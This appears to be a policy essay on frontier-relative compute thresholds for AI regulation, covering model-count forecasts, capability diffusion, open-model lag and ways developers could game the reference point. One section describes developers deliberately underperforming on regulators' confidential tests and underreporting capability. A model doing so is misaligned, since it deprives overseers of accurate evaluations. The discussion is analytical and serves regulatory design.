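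The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". This clause resembles a relative test, but it compares models with a fixed 2024 standard rather than the current frontier. As methods improved, it would have covered smaller and smaller training runs, whereas a comparison with the current frontier would have released older models. Legislators replaced the clause with the $100 million cost test after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation.

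The Institute for Law & AI article discusses using what regulators already understand as another reference point. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it isn't on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency, and anyone who wants to make a new chemical needs permission first. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering each one once regulators knew its capabilities and risks. The threshold would then move with progress in safety research rather than progress in the industry. But the regulator would still need a way to tell whether a new model was unfamiliar, and might have to fall back on compute.

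### What Kumar and Manning forecast

The main argument for a relative threshold is that it keeps the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning tested this in April 2025 with a forecast to the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's data on past models to project how much compute all developers together would use for training each year. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, they gave a median and a 90 per cent interval for the count at each fixed threshold.

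| Measure | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| New models each year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16, depending on the year | – |

The first two counts are cumulative and accelerate, with more new models crossing each fixed threshold every year than the year before. The relative count stays almost level. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose developers release n models a year, and a share p of them use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. The number covered is then

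n × p

This formula doesn't include the size of the largest training run. If every developer doubles its training compute, the threshold doubles too, and the same models remain above it.

The steadiness therefore depends on the assumptions that n doesn't grow much and that developers keep dividing compute in about the same way. The forecast mostly assumes the second rather than testing it. Kumar and Manning also calculated results for distances of 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. The same arithmetic applies, so a wider band covers more models but is no less steady if both assumptions hold.

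Epoch AI's public estimates show roughly how much coverage depends on the distance allowed from the frontier. In mid-2025 its list included 25 models above 10^25 with a numerical estimate, and the largest was xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26. Two of the 25 were within half an order of magnitude of Grok 3 (about a third of its compute), six were within one order, and 19 were within one and a half (about a 32nd). Widening the band from half an order to one and a half would therefore cover almost ten times as many of these models.

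### A second forecast, with less certainty

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which appeared a month later, Epoch AI has to choose the number of models near the frontier as an input, whereas Kumar and Manning calculate it. Epoch AI also has to choose the investment in the largest run and the total number of models a year. Three further inputs are the price of computing, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and treats models built on the same pre-training run as one.

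The report describes three scenarios. The middle one extends past trends, and the others are meant to be plausible extremes.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

The number of models near the frontier is proportionally less certain than the number above 10^26. The aggressive scenario has almost 19 times as many models near the frontier as the conservative one, and about nine times as many above 10^26. But the absolute numbers matter more for a regulator's workload. An office that prepares for 11 models a year can probably cope with 56, but would find it much harder to cope with 528.

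The historical record also gives only modest support for a steady count. Since 2010, the median number of models near the frontier has been three a year. The number has grown by about 11 per cent a year, though Epoch AI calls that trend weak. The way developers divide compute has also varied, and using the 2010 pattern instead of the 2017 one can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

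Total spending on training limits how many models a frontier-relative threshold can cover. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all the year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, which leaves about four times the largest run's compute for the others. If a covered model needs at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, at most 40 others can qualify, however many companies compete. If the threshold is half an order of magnitude below the largest run, or about a third of its compute, the limit is 12 others. A fixed threshold has no comparable limit, because total compute keeps growing while the threshold stays the same.

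### If the largest runs stop growing

If the largest run stays the same size, a threshold set at a tenth of it is in effect fixed, and other developers can catch up. Suppose six developers' largest runs are 1, 1/3, 1/10, 1/30, 1/100 and 1/300 of the leader's. While all six grow at the same rate, the one-tenth rule covers three of them. If the leader stops growing and the others keep growing fivefold a year until they reach its level, the rule covers four after one year, five after two and all six after three.

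Kumar and Manning put 31 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run in 2024, when the frontier was close to the rest of the industry. That is about twice as many as in any later year of their forecast. The largest run on Epoch AI's list before 2025 was about 5 × 10^25, and many companies could afford a run a tenth that size, or 5 × 10^24.

Growth in training compute could slow for several reasons. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of this growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips to compensate. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, disappointing results discourage companies from building larger clusters.

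A scheduled increase fails in the opposite way, by covering too few models. Suppose a legislature had set its threshold at a tenth of Grok 3's training compute in February 2025, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and raised it fivefold a year in line with the trend. By November 2026 the threshold would have reached about 7.7 × 10^26, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and above every other publicly known model. Only a maximum, such as half the compute of the largest training run, would have prevented this, and applying it would still require someone to measure the frontier.

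### If one run leaps ahead

Grok 3's release would also have raised the threshold suddenly. Before then, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and a one-tenth rule would have covered all 18 earlier models with numerical estimates. On the day xAI released Grok 3, the threshold would have risen from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. Only Gemini 1.0 Ultra would still have been above it, by less than the likely error in the estimate. The other 17, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have dropped out, although their capabilities had not changed and millions of people were using them.

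A group of models can be a steadier reference point than a single model, depending on how the rule summarises the group. Grok 3 left the median of the five largest estimates unchanged at 3.8 × 10^25, because a median moves only when several developers have scaled up. The average of the same five would have tripled, from 4.0 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, since one very large number pulls up an average.

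The median is lower than the record, so a threshold tied to the median has to be set closer to it. By mid-2025 the median of the top five had risen to 6.4 × 10^25. A threshold at a tenth of that would cover all 25 models with estimates, compared with six for a threshold at a tenth of Grok 3's compute. A threshold at half the median would cover 11.

A threshold based on rank also limits the effect of a single jump, since a new model that enters the top ten displaces only one other. If the threshold is instead set at the performance of the best open model, one unusually strong open release exempts every closed model that it matches. That may be the right outcome if the aim is to stop rivals from acquiring a capability, because they now have it, but it makes less sense if the aim is to have developers test and secure their most dangerous models.

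### If frontier models come from smaller runs

A compute threshold, whether fixed or relative, misses strong models trained efficiently, such as the Claude models in IT之家's report. A relative threshold can make the problem worse because it rises with the largest training run, even a wasteful one. If one developer uses ten times as much compute as its rivals to train a model no better than theirs, the rivals' models can fall below the threshold.

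An efficient developer can have the same effect on its own models. If Anthropic's next pre-training run used the 1.5 × 10^27 operations that Nesov guessed in backslashN's thread and became the reference point, the threshold would be 1.5 × 10^26. Every Claude model below 10^26 would then be exempt, however capable it was.

Ranking developers instead of models would partly solve this. A rule that covered all the models of the five developers with the largest training runs would include their smaller, efficient models too. But it would miss a company that trained only small, efficient models.

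A threshold based on capability accounts for efficiency better than one based on compute, but the measure has to include everything that makes a model strong. Pre-training loss, for example, would capture an efficient run that a compute threshold missed, but not the gains from reinforcement learning that Kaplan mentions.

### How the forecasts have held up

Kumar and Manning's relative count of 14 models for 2025 looks reasonable. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI's list included five 2025 models with estimated training compute above a tenth of Grok 3's, one of them Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth. Another five, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. A half-year total of five to ten is compatible with 14 for the full year. The evidence is thin, because most of these estimates are rough and at least 22 other models might have exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

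The forecasts for fixed thresholds are harder to check. Epoch AI's median projection was about ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, and its mid-2025 list had two. It projected 80 by the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81. Anthropic's smaller runs suggest that both forecasts could be too high.

Publicly known training runs have also grown much more slowly than Epoch AI's projection assumed. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Growth at that rate from Grok 3 would have led to a run of about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, 13 times the estimate for Grok 4. Grok 3 was unusually large for its time, so some slowdown afterwards was likely, and companies may have trained larger models without publishing the figures.

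If a regulator today set a threshold at one-tenth of the frontier, using Grok 4 as the reference point might cover some of the Claude models below 10^26. Using David Sacks's figure of 10^27 would cover none of them, because the threshold would be 10^26.

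## Should the line rise with the frontier if the danger stays the same?

The main objection to a frontier-relative threshold is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It can still do so after a stronger model comes out, but a line that moves with the frontier will eventually release it. The argument has four premises:

1. A model that can help someone cause mass harm is no safer because a stronger model exists.
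2. A relative threshold stops covering models with that capability once the frontier has moved far enough ahead.
3. By then, more people can afford to train or run such a model.
4. Scrutiny of these models still prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

If all four are true, the rule lifts its duties from dangerous models just as they spread.

The growth rates given earlier show how soon this could happen. Suppose a developer first reaches a dangerous capability with the largest training run of the day, 10^26 operations, and the rule covers every model above a tenth of the largest run. The largest run then grows fivefold a year, while the compute needed for the capability falls 2.83-fold a year. After t years, a new model with the capability escapes the rule if

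2.83^(−t) < 0.1 × 5^t

The relative line stops covering new models with the capability after about 10 months, when the training run costs roughly $20 million instead of $70 million. A fixed line at 10^25, where the relative line started, would have covered them for 27 months.

The original model stays covered for 17 months, and its developer has presumably tested it by then. The objection therefore matters most for new models from other developers, although the original model's weights still need protection from theft.

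### Who gets there first, and who follows

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the same progress that spreads a capability also moves the frontier. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations b the money buys, and algorithms determine what performance p those operations produce:

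b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can reach higher levels than before (the "performance effect").

The paper describes three kinds of developer: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little money. At first, none of them can train a model with a dangerous "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the biggest spenders reach it first, then the companies with moderate budgets, and eventually the individuals and academic groups. By then, the biggest spenders have advanced further and may have found another dangerous capability.

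The interval before a dangerous capability reaches malicious people is a warning period. The conference version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, calls it the "critical period" for preparing regulation and defences. Neither version estimates its length, but a simple case gives some idea. Assume that performance depends only on spending multiplied by efficiency, and that efficiency grows g-fold a year. If the leader spends L and a follower spends F, the follower reaches the leader's level after

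log(L / F) / log(g) years

The table uses two rates for the yearly fall in the price of a given capability. The slower rate, 4.2-fold, combines the eight-month halving time with cheaper computing. The faster rate, 15-fold, replaces the halving time with Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain from better algorithms.

| Follower's budget as a share of the leader's | Warning at 4.2-fold a year | Warning at 15-fold a year |
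|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 1/100 | 38 months | 20 months |
| 1/1,000 | 58 months | 31 months |

This calculation keeps three of the paper's simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone gets efficiency gains at the same time, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which lengthens the warning because the leader reaches the capability sooner, but doesn't delay the others. Secrecy does delay followers. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

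The assumption about access matters most. If a leading developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, other people get the capability without paying for training. The warning period then ends immediately for anyone with enough hardware to run the model.

A brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) offers a rival account, in which small developers catch up even without help. It argues that each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement, so "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. In the formula above, diminishing returns don't shorten the wait for a given capability, because the wait depends only on budgets and efficiency. But they shrink the leader's advantage during that time, which matters if society relies on stronger models for defence. If leaders respond by spending less, the wait also gets shorter.

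### How long the warning lasts in practice

Most measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated open models' average lag on its capability index since January 2023, and it repeated the exercise in May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. This gave a lag of four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

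Epoch AI thinks this may understate the true gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, whose questions developers can see.

Other researchers have measured particular dangers, especially cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to cyber skills.

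*SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software vulnerabilities, measures from an earlier point, when any system first shows a capability, including systems that only a laboratory can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the latest figures for general ability.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
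| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
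| *SoK*, November 2026 | Finding and confirming software flaws | At most 10 to 14 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, general ability | 93 days |

Most of these lags are shorter than the simple formula gives for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, while Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many. Grok 4's figure is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. But Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold of 10^25, and it would be far below a threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute.

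Capabilities also reach ordinary hardware quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Open models can become more dangerous while staying the same distance behind the frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Kimi, an open model whose weights became public in November, matched Mythos, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the cyber capability of freely available models had risen. A rule based only on distance from the frontier would treat the best open models of late 2025 and late 2026 alike, although the newer one can carry out harder attacks.

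Defenders may not have the whole lag to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the time between two release dates from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute model and the time anyone needs to deploy an attack or a defence. A company that learns of a new capability only when the closed model comes out may have four months to replace software that it normally replaces every few years.

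### New dangers and scarce examiners

Defenders of relative thresholds reply that new dangers appear first in the most capable systems, so if the strongest model turns out to be harmless, testing weaker ones is mostly a waste of time.

Transformer bases its case on what it calls "anticipated" risks, capabilities that models lack today but may soon develop. Its essay proposed testing every model trained with more compute than GPT-4 and raising the line if GPT-5-level models showed nothing dangerous. If the tests instead showed that a model could help an amateur build a bioweapon, they would give regulators no reason to exempt the next model that could do the same. The essay leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

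Unknown dangers may also come from models behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues worry about drug-discovery tools like MegaSyn and tools similar to AlphaFold, a protein predictor that took only about 10^20 operations to train. A model's general rank is also a poor guide to its particular skills. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was about to become an open model, and found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber skills.

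Tests of the leader's model also don't show how a follower's model will behave. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. Two equally capable models can therefore pose different risks if one company trained its model to refuse such questions and the other didn't, or did so badly.

A more practical reply is that regulators can examine only a few models. This is convincing for deep testing by specialists. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier, a workload that an office could plan for. But a limit on the number of tests doesn't determine which models should be tested. An office that can test 15 models, and already knows which capability it fears, could test ten frontier models and five trailing models that probably have that capability. Other duties, such as protecting weights or reporting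 incidents, take much less of the regulator's time.

### Can defences take over?

A dangerous model also may not stay equally dangerous, because the harm it can do depends on the world around it. A model that finds flaws in old software is less useful to a criminal once everyone has fixed them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find such flaws first. Governments could also control other things an attacker needs, for example by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

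The events of 2026 give this reply mixed support. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, an open model that Barry put six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The published fixes revealed the flaws, so the defence helped the attacker until users received the update.

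People who follow open models disagree about whether they help attackers or defenders more. Lambert (2026) revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a month in which researchers disclosed a series of critical software flaws. Security teams were strained, but Lambert took the extra people and effort going into repairs as a sign that the system was working. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same tools could stop many other attacks. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

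Defence may be harder in biology than in software. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker predictor. If defence is impossible, they think governments may have to prevent the capability from spreading.

When defences do work, regulators have a good reason to stop covering a capability. But under a relative threshold, coverage depends on the size of other companies' training runs. In the example at the start of this section, new models with the dangerous capability are no longer covered after 10 months, whether or not anyone has built a defence by then. Officials who wanted to rely on defences would have to check them directly.

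### When an equal model is already free

The last reply concerns marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Safeguards on a model prevent very little if a criminal can download an equally good one, just as export controls prevent little if buyers can get an equivalent product from another country (foreign availability). Like the arguments about cost, this is an objection to the premise that scrutiny still prevents enough harm.

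OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 is the most persuasive example for the reply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that evidence, publishing gpt-oss-120b gave would-be attackers little that they couldn't already get from other open models.

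On the same test, the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Marginal risk includes only the small danger added by one more release and leaves out the danger from all such models together, which may have been large.

Small steps can also add up. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to two points higher on Epoch AI's index than the best free one. Four successive releases could raise the best free model's score by eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and each developer could truthfully say it had added little.

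California's SB 53 partly blocks this route. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information is already available, but not a rival's free model. The drawback is that it may have to assess and manage a risk that it can no longer do much to reduce.

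The marginal-risk argument also supports only one kind of relative threshold, which exempts models no stronger than the best open one. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute could exempt a closed model that is more dangerous than anything people can download, even though scrutiny of that model can still reduce risk.

The reply is weakest before the first open release of a dangerous capability, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Yet The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and reportedly did not cover open ones.

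### Finding a danger and containing one

SB 53's findings contain both sides of this argument. Legislators wanted to "track the frontier" of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it, but they also expected that models behind the frontier might one day become dangerous. Yet under the yearly review in AGORA's text of the law, officials are supposed to keep the definition of a frontier model fitted to models "at the frontier". If they do, their recommendations won't extend the law to dangerous models behind the frontier.

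*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised the state to choose thresholds according to the outcome it wants, and to be ready to replace the metric as well as its cutoff value. For AI models, the desired outcome largely determines which way the threshold should move.

When a line is meant to help find unknown dangers, there is good reason to raise it with the frontier. Most new capabilities appear there first, examiners are scarce, and finding no danger in a strong model is some evidence that weaker ones don't pose it either. The line should still provide for specialised tools and models with unusual training.

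If a line is meant to contain a known danger, regulators have reason to keep it at the capability that makes a model dangerous. If they express it in training compute, they have to lower it as methods improve, because the same capability then takes less compute to reach. They could remove the line once defences work, or once the capability is so widely available that controlling one more model would achieve almost nothing.

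## Can the reference point be gamed?

If a threshold follows the frontier, anyone who can shift the reference point, or what officials believe about it, can change the rule for everybody. A developer's choices then also affect whether its rivals have duties, whereas under a fixed threshold it can only try to get its own model below the line.

Raising the threshold helps some companies more than others. A developer whose models are just above it gains if it rises. The leading developer gains less, because a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run always covers the model from that run, so raising it exempts only the leader's smaller models. The leader may even prefer a low threshold that burdens smaller competitors.

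Six hypothetical developers have largest training runs of 5 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26, 10^26, 6 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 operations and would cover the first five developers.

### Hiding the largest run

Suppose the leader finishes its run of 5 × 10^26 and tells nobody. The largest known run is then 3 × 10^26, so the official line stays at 3 × 10^25 and still covers the sixth developer, which would have been released if the leader had disclosed its run. The leader has no duties for its best model until somebody finds out about it. It gives up sales of that model but can still use it for its own research or train smaller models on its outputs.

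A company could game the reference point more cheaply by selling its model but keeping the training compute secret, so that the regulator has to estimate the frontier. Most companies already keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and it is only a possibility that any would do so to move a legal threshold.

### One very large run

A company can also raise the threshold by paying for a larger training run. If the leader trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27. The largest earlier model took 5 × 10^26, so the rule would cover only the new one.

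The leader would pay for all of this and share the benefit with its rivals. The run would take about 7 billion H100-hours and cost $14 billion, at the $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed assumed earlier. No company would spend that to avoid writing safety reports, but one might spend it to avoid a rule that could block its products.

Smaller moves cost much less. To free a model trained with C operations, a company needs a run larger than

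C / k

where k is the fraction in the rule. With k at 0.1, the run has to be ten times as large as the model it frees. With k at 0.5 it has to be only twice as large, so a line close to the frontier is easier to move. A leader that was going to use 5 × 10^26 operations anyway could use 7 × 10^26 for about $280 million more. That would lift the line to 7 × 10^25 and free any model trained with 6 × 10^25, and the leader would probably get a better model for its money. It could also pad the total with calculations that improve nothing, or use 8-bit operations, which are cheaper and which current laws count like any others.

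xAI's Grok 3 would have raised a one-tenth line about ninefold in 2025, but xAI had ordinary commercial reasons to train it. A run enlarged to move a line is, again, only a possibility, and a regulator would struggle to recognise one. Kumar and Manning found that the largest run's share of all the compute used to train that year's notable models varied from 46 per cent in 2020 to about 10 per cent in 2024. The maximum therefore jumps around even when nobody is manipulating it.

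The same run would affect other reference points differently. The median of the top five developers' largest runs is 2 × 10^26, so a threshold set at a quarter of the median also starts at 5 × 10^25. Another option is to keep the one-tenth rule but limit the threshold's rise to, say, threefold a year.

| Rule | Line after a run of 10^28 | Earlier models still covered, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the largest run | 10^27 | 0 |
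| A quarter of the median, if the leader makes the run | 5 × 10^25 | 5 |
| A quarter of the median, if a newcomer makes the run | 7.5 × 10^25 | 4 |
| One tenth of the largest run, capped: first year | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Capped: second year | 4.5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Capped: third year | 10^27 | 0 |

The median doesn't move when the leader makes the run, because the leader was already above it. If a newcomer makes the run, everyone else drops one place in the ranking, so the median rises to the next developer's figure. With the cap, the threshold still reaches the level the uncapped rule would have set immediately, but it takes three years, and larger runs may have become normal by then.

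### Splitting a run or failing a test

A developer just above the threshold can divide its work to fall below it. It might train two models of 3 × 10^25 operations instead of one of 6 × 10^25 and send each user's question to the model that suits it better. Or it might stop a run early, name the result, and describe the rest of the training as an adaptation of an existing model. Splitting usually lowers quality somewhat, but relabelling has almost no downside for the developer if the rule counts each stage separately.

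Splitting a run mostly helps the developer that does it, and it works best for a developer near the threshold. If the leader split its run in half, the runner-up's 3 × 10^26 would become the reference point and the threshold would fall to 3 × 10^25, still far below either half. The leader would have to split its run into 17 pieces to get every piece below the threshold.

A developer could game a capability index by deliberately doing badly on the tests. Low public scores would put off customers, so the temptation would be greater on a regulator's confidential tests. A large gap between the two sets of results would be a warning sign. If the strongest model underperforms, the best score falls, and so does a threshold set a fixed distance below it, which puts weaker models from other companies above the threshold.

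Model developers could possibly game the reference point in these ways. Chip companies have designed products around a limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20, but those limits were fixed, so Nvidia's designs freed only its own products from the restrictions.

### Giving a model away

Some rules would exempt any model no stronger than the best one with open weights, as the AI Diffusion rule did for exports. A company can raise that threshold by publishing the weights of a stronger model. In the earlier example of ten invented models, the best open model in the second year scored 154, and three closed models scored 160, 163 and 165. If the developer of the model at 163 published its weights, the rule would cover only the model at 165. If the developer of the model at 165 published its weights, the rule would cover no models, even though anyone could then download the strongest one.

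A company that releases its model's weights gives up exclusive sales and can never take the weights back. That matters less to a company that earns its money from chips, cloud computing or advertising than to one that sells access to its models. Every closed developer at or below the published score benefits from the release. Companies release open models for many reasons, and the AI Diffusion rule lasted only from January to May 2025, so a release timed to raise a legal threshold is also only a possibility.

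The reference point can also be distorted less deliberately. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, so an index built mainly from public ones would overrate the best open model and exempt some closed models that are stronger than it.

### Misstating a rival's strength

Where the reference point is a foreign rival, as in the SCALE Act's limit of 1.1 times China's best mass-produced chip, interested parties only have to influence officials' estimate of the rival's performance. American exporters gain if officials overestimate Huawei's chips, because the limit rises in proportion. So do Chinese AI companies that want to import American chips. People who want tight controls gain from a low estimate, and so does Huawei, which would face weaker competition at home.

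Arguing for a convenient number takes little effort. In the dispute over the Ascend 910C, people with opposite aims believe different things about the same chip, but this doesn't show that anyone is deliberately misstating the facts.

If Commerce applied the bill's production test to each chip model separately, Huawei could also divide its output among several similar models so that none qualified. That would shut out all American sales, but it would make Huawei's production somewhat less efficient. Nobody has had a reason to do this yet, because the bill hasn't become law.

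### Collusion and the ratchet effect

Economists have studied rules of this kind since the 1980s, mostly for local monopolies such as water companies. A regulator that sets each company's price from its own costs gives it no reason to cut them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed setting the price from the costs of similar companies instead. With two companies, the rule is

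highest price for company 1 = cost of company 2

and the other way round. A company that cuts its costs keeps the saving, because its own price doesn't change, so both companies cut their costs to the efficient level.

Shleifer also saw the weakness, which he called "susceptibility to collusive manipulation". If both companies let their costs rise, both can charge more. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2003) tested this in a laboratory with pairs of players who set costs repeatedly. Some pairs played under Shleifer's rule, and others under a rule that based both prices on the average of the two costs. The payoffs per round were as follows.

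| | Other company's cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 144 | 353 |
| Both collude | 400 | 400 |
| One breaks the deal while the other keeps it | 544 for the one that breaks it | 441 for the one that breaks it |

If breaking the deal ends it for good, a player will stick to it as long as

r ≤ (collude − compete) / (break − collude)

where r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a player values a payoff that comes one round later. For Shleifer's rule this gives (400 − 144) / (544 − 400), or about 1.8, and for the average about 1.1. Collusion should therefore survive with less patient players under Shleifer's rule, because they have so much to lose if it ends. The experiment agreed. Players colluded perfectly more often under Shleifer's rule, and total welfare was lower, although in theory that rule is the efficient one. The Dutch energy regulator had noticed the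 same trade-off in 2001. Leaving a company's own figures out of its yardstick removes its individual reason to manipulate them, but the group still has one.

*Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) found that, in theory, adding companies of equal size can make collusion easier, and the effect was stronger in its laboratory experiments than the theory predicted. Differences in size should make collusion harder. Frontier AI developers are few, but their training runs differ a lot, and they have different interests in where the threshold is set. An agreement to move it would probably require some of them to pay others. The risk of collusion would be greater under a rule requiring every company to match the best safeguards in the industry, because all of them would gain if those safeguards stayed mediocre.

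A reference point can also discourage progress. Weitzman (1980), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, analysed planners who raise a factory's target after a good year. The manager learns to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. In a simple version, a manager earns a bonus b for each unit above target, and each year the target closes a share λ of the gap between itself and the factory's output. With an interest rate r, an extra unit is really worth

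b × r / (r + λ)

If the target closes half the gap each year and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the manager keeps only a sixth of the bonus and loses the rest to higher targets later. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* describes the same problem for regulated companies, which expect stricter terms once they reveal that their costs are low.

The SCALE Act would put Huawei in a similar position, because whenever the company's best qualifying chip improved, the ceiling for its American competitors would rise too. A model developer would be in this position if officials responded to each strong test result with heavier obligations the next year.

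Competition may prevent much of this. In experiments with workers and employers, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. An AI company that held back would lose customers to its rivals. But competition would not stop it from building the stronger model and reporting less than it knew.

### How banks manage a relative score

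Rules for the world's largest banks provide better evidence, because banks have been subject to a relative score for years. Regulators require global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could threaten the whole financial system, to fund themselves with extra capital. The amount depends on a score calculated by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors.

The score combines more than a dozen measures of a bank's activity. For each one, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, explain that this gives each bank a reason to cut its activity when it expects the others to cut theirs. Suppose a bank has 100 units of some activity and the whole sample has 2,000, so the bank's share is 5 per cent, or 500 basis points. If all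 the other banks cut their activity by a tenth, the total falls to 1,810 and the bank's share rises to 552 basis points, although its own activity hasn't changed. It can get back to 500 by cutting a tenth as well, but if all the banks do this, nobody's score changes.

The committee used figures from the end of the year, so a bank could cut its activity for a few days and then restore it, a practice called window dressing. Torstensson and Welz look at repos, which are very short-term loans secured by bonds. Large banks in the euro area start to reduce them six or seven days before the end of the year and take more than ten days afterwards to return to the earlier volume. The total volume has fallen by as much as a quarter.

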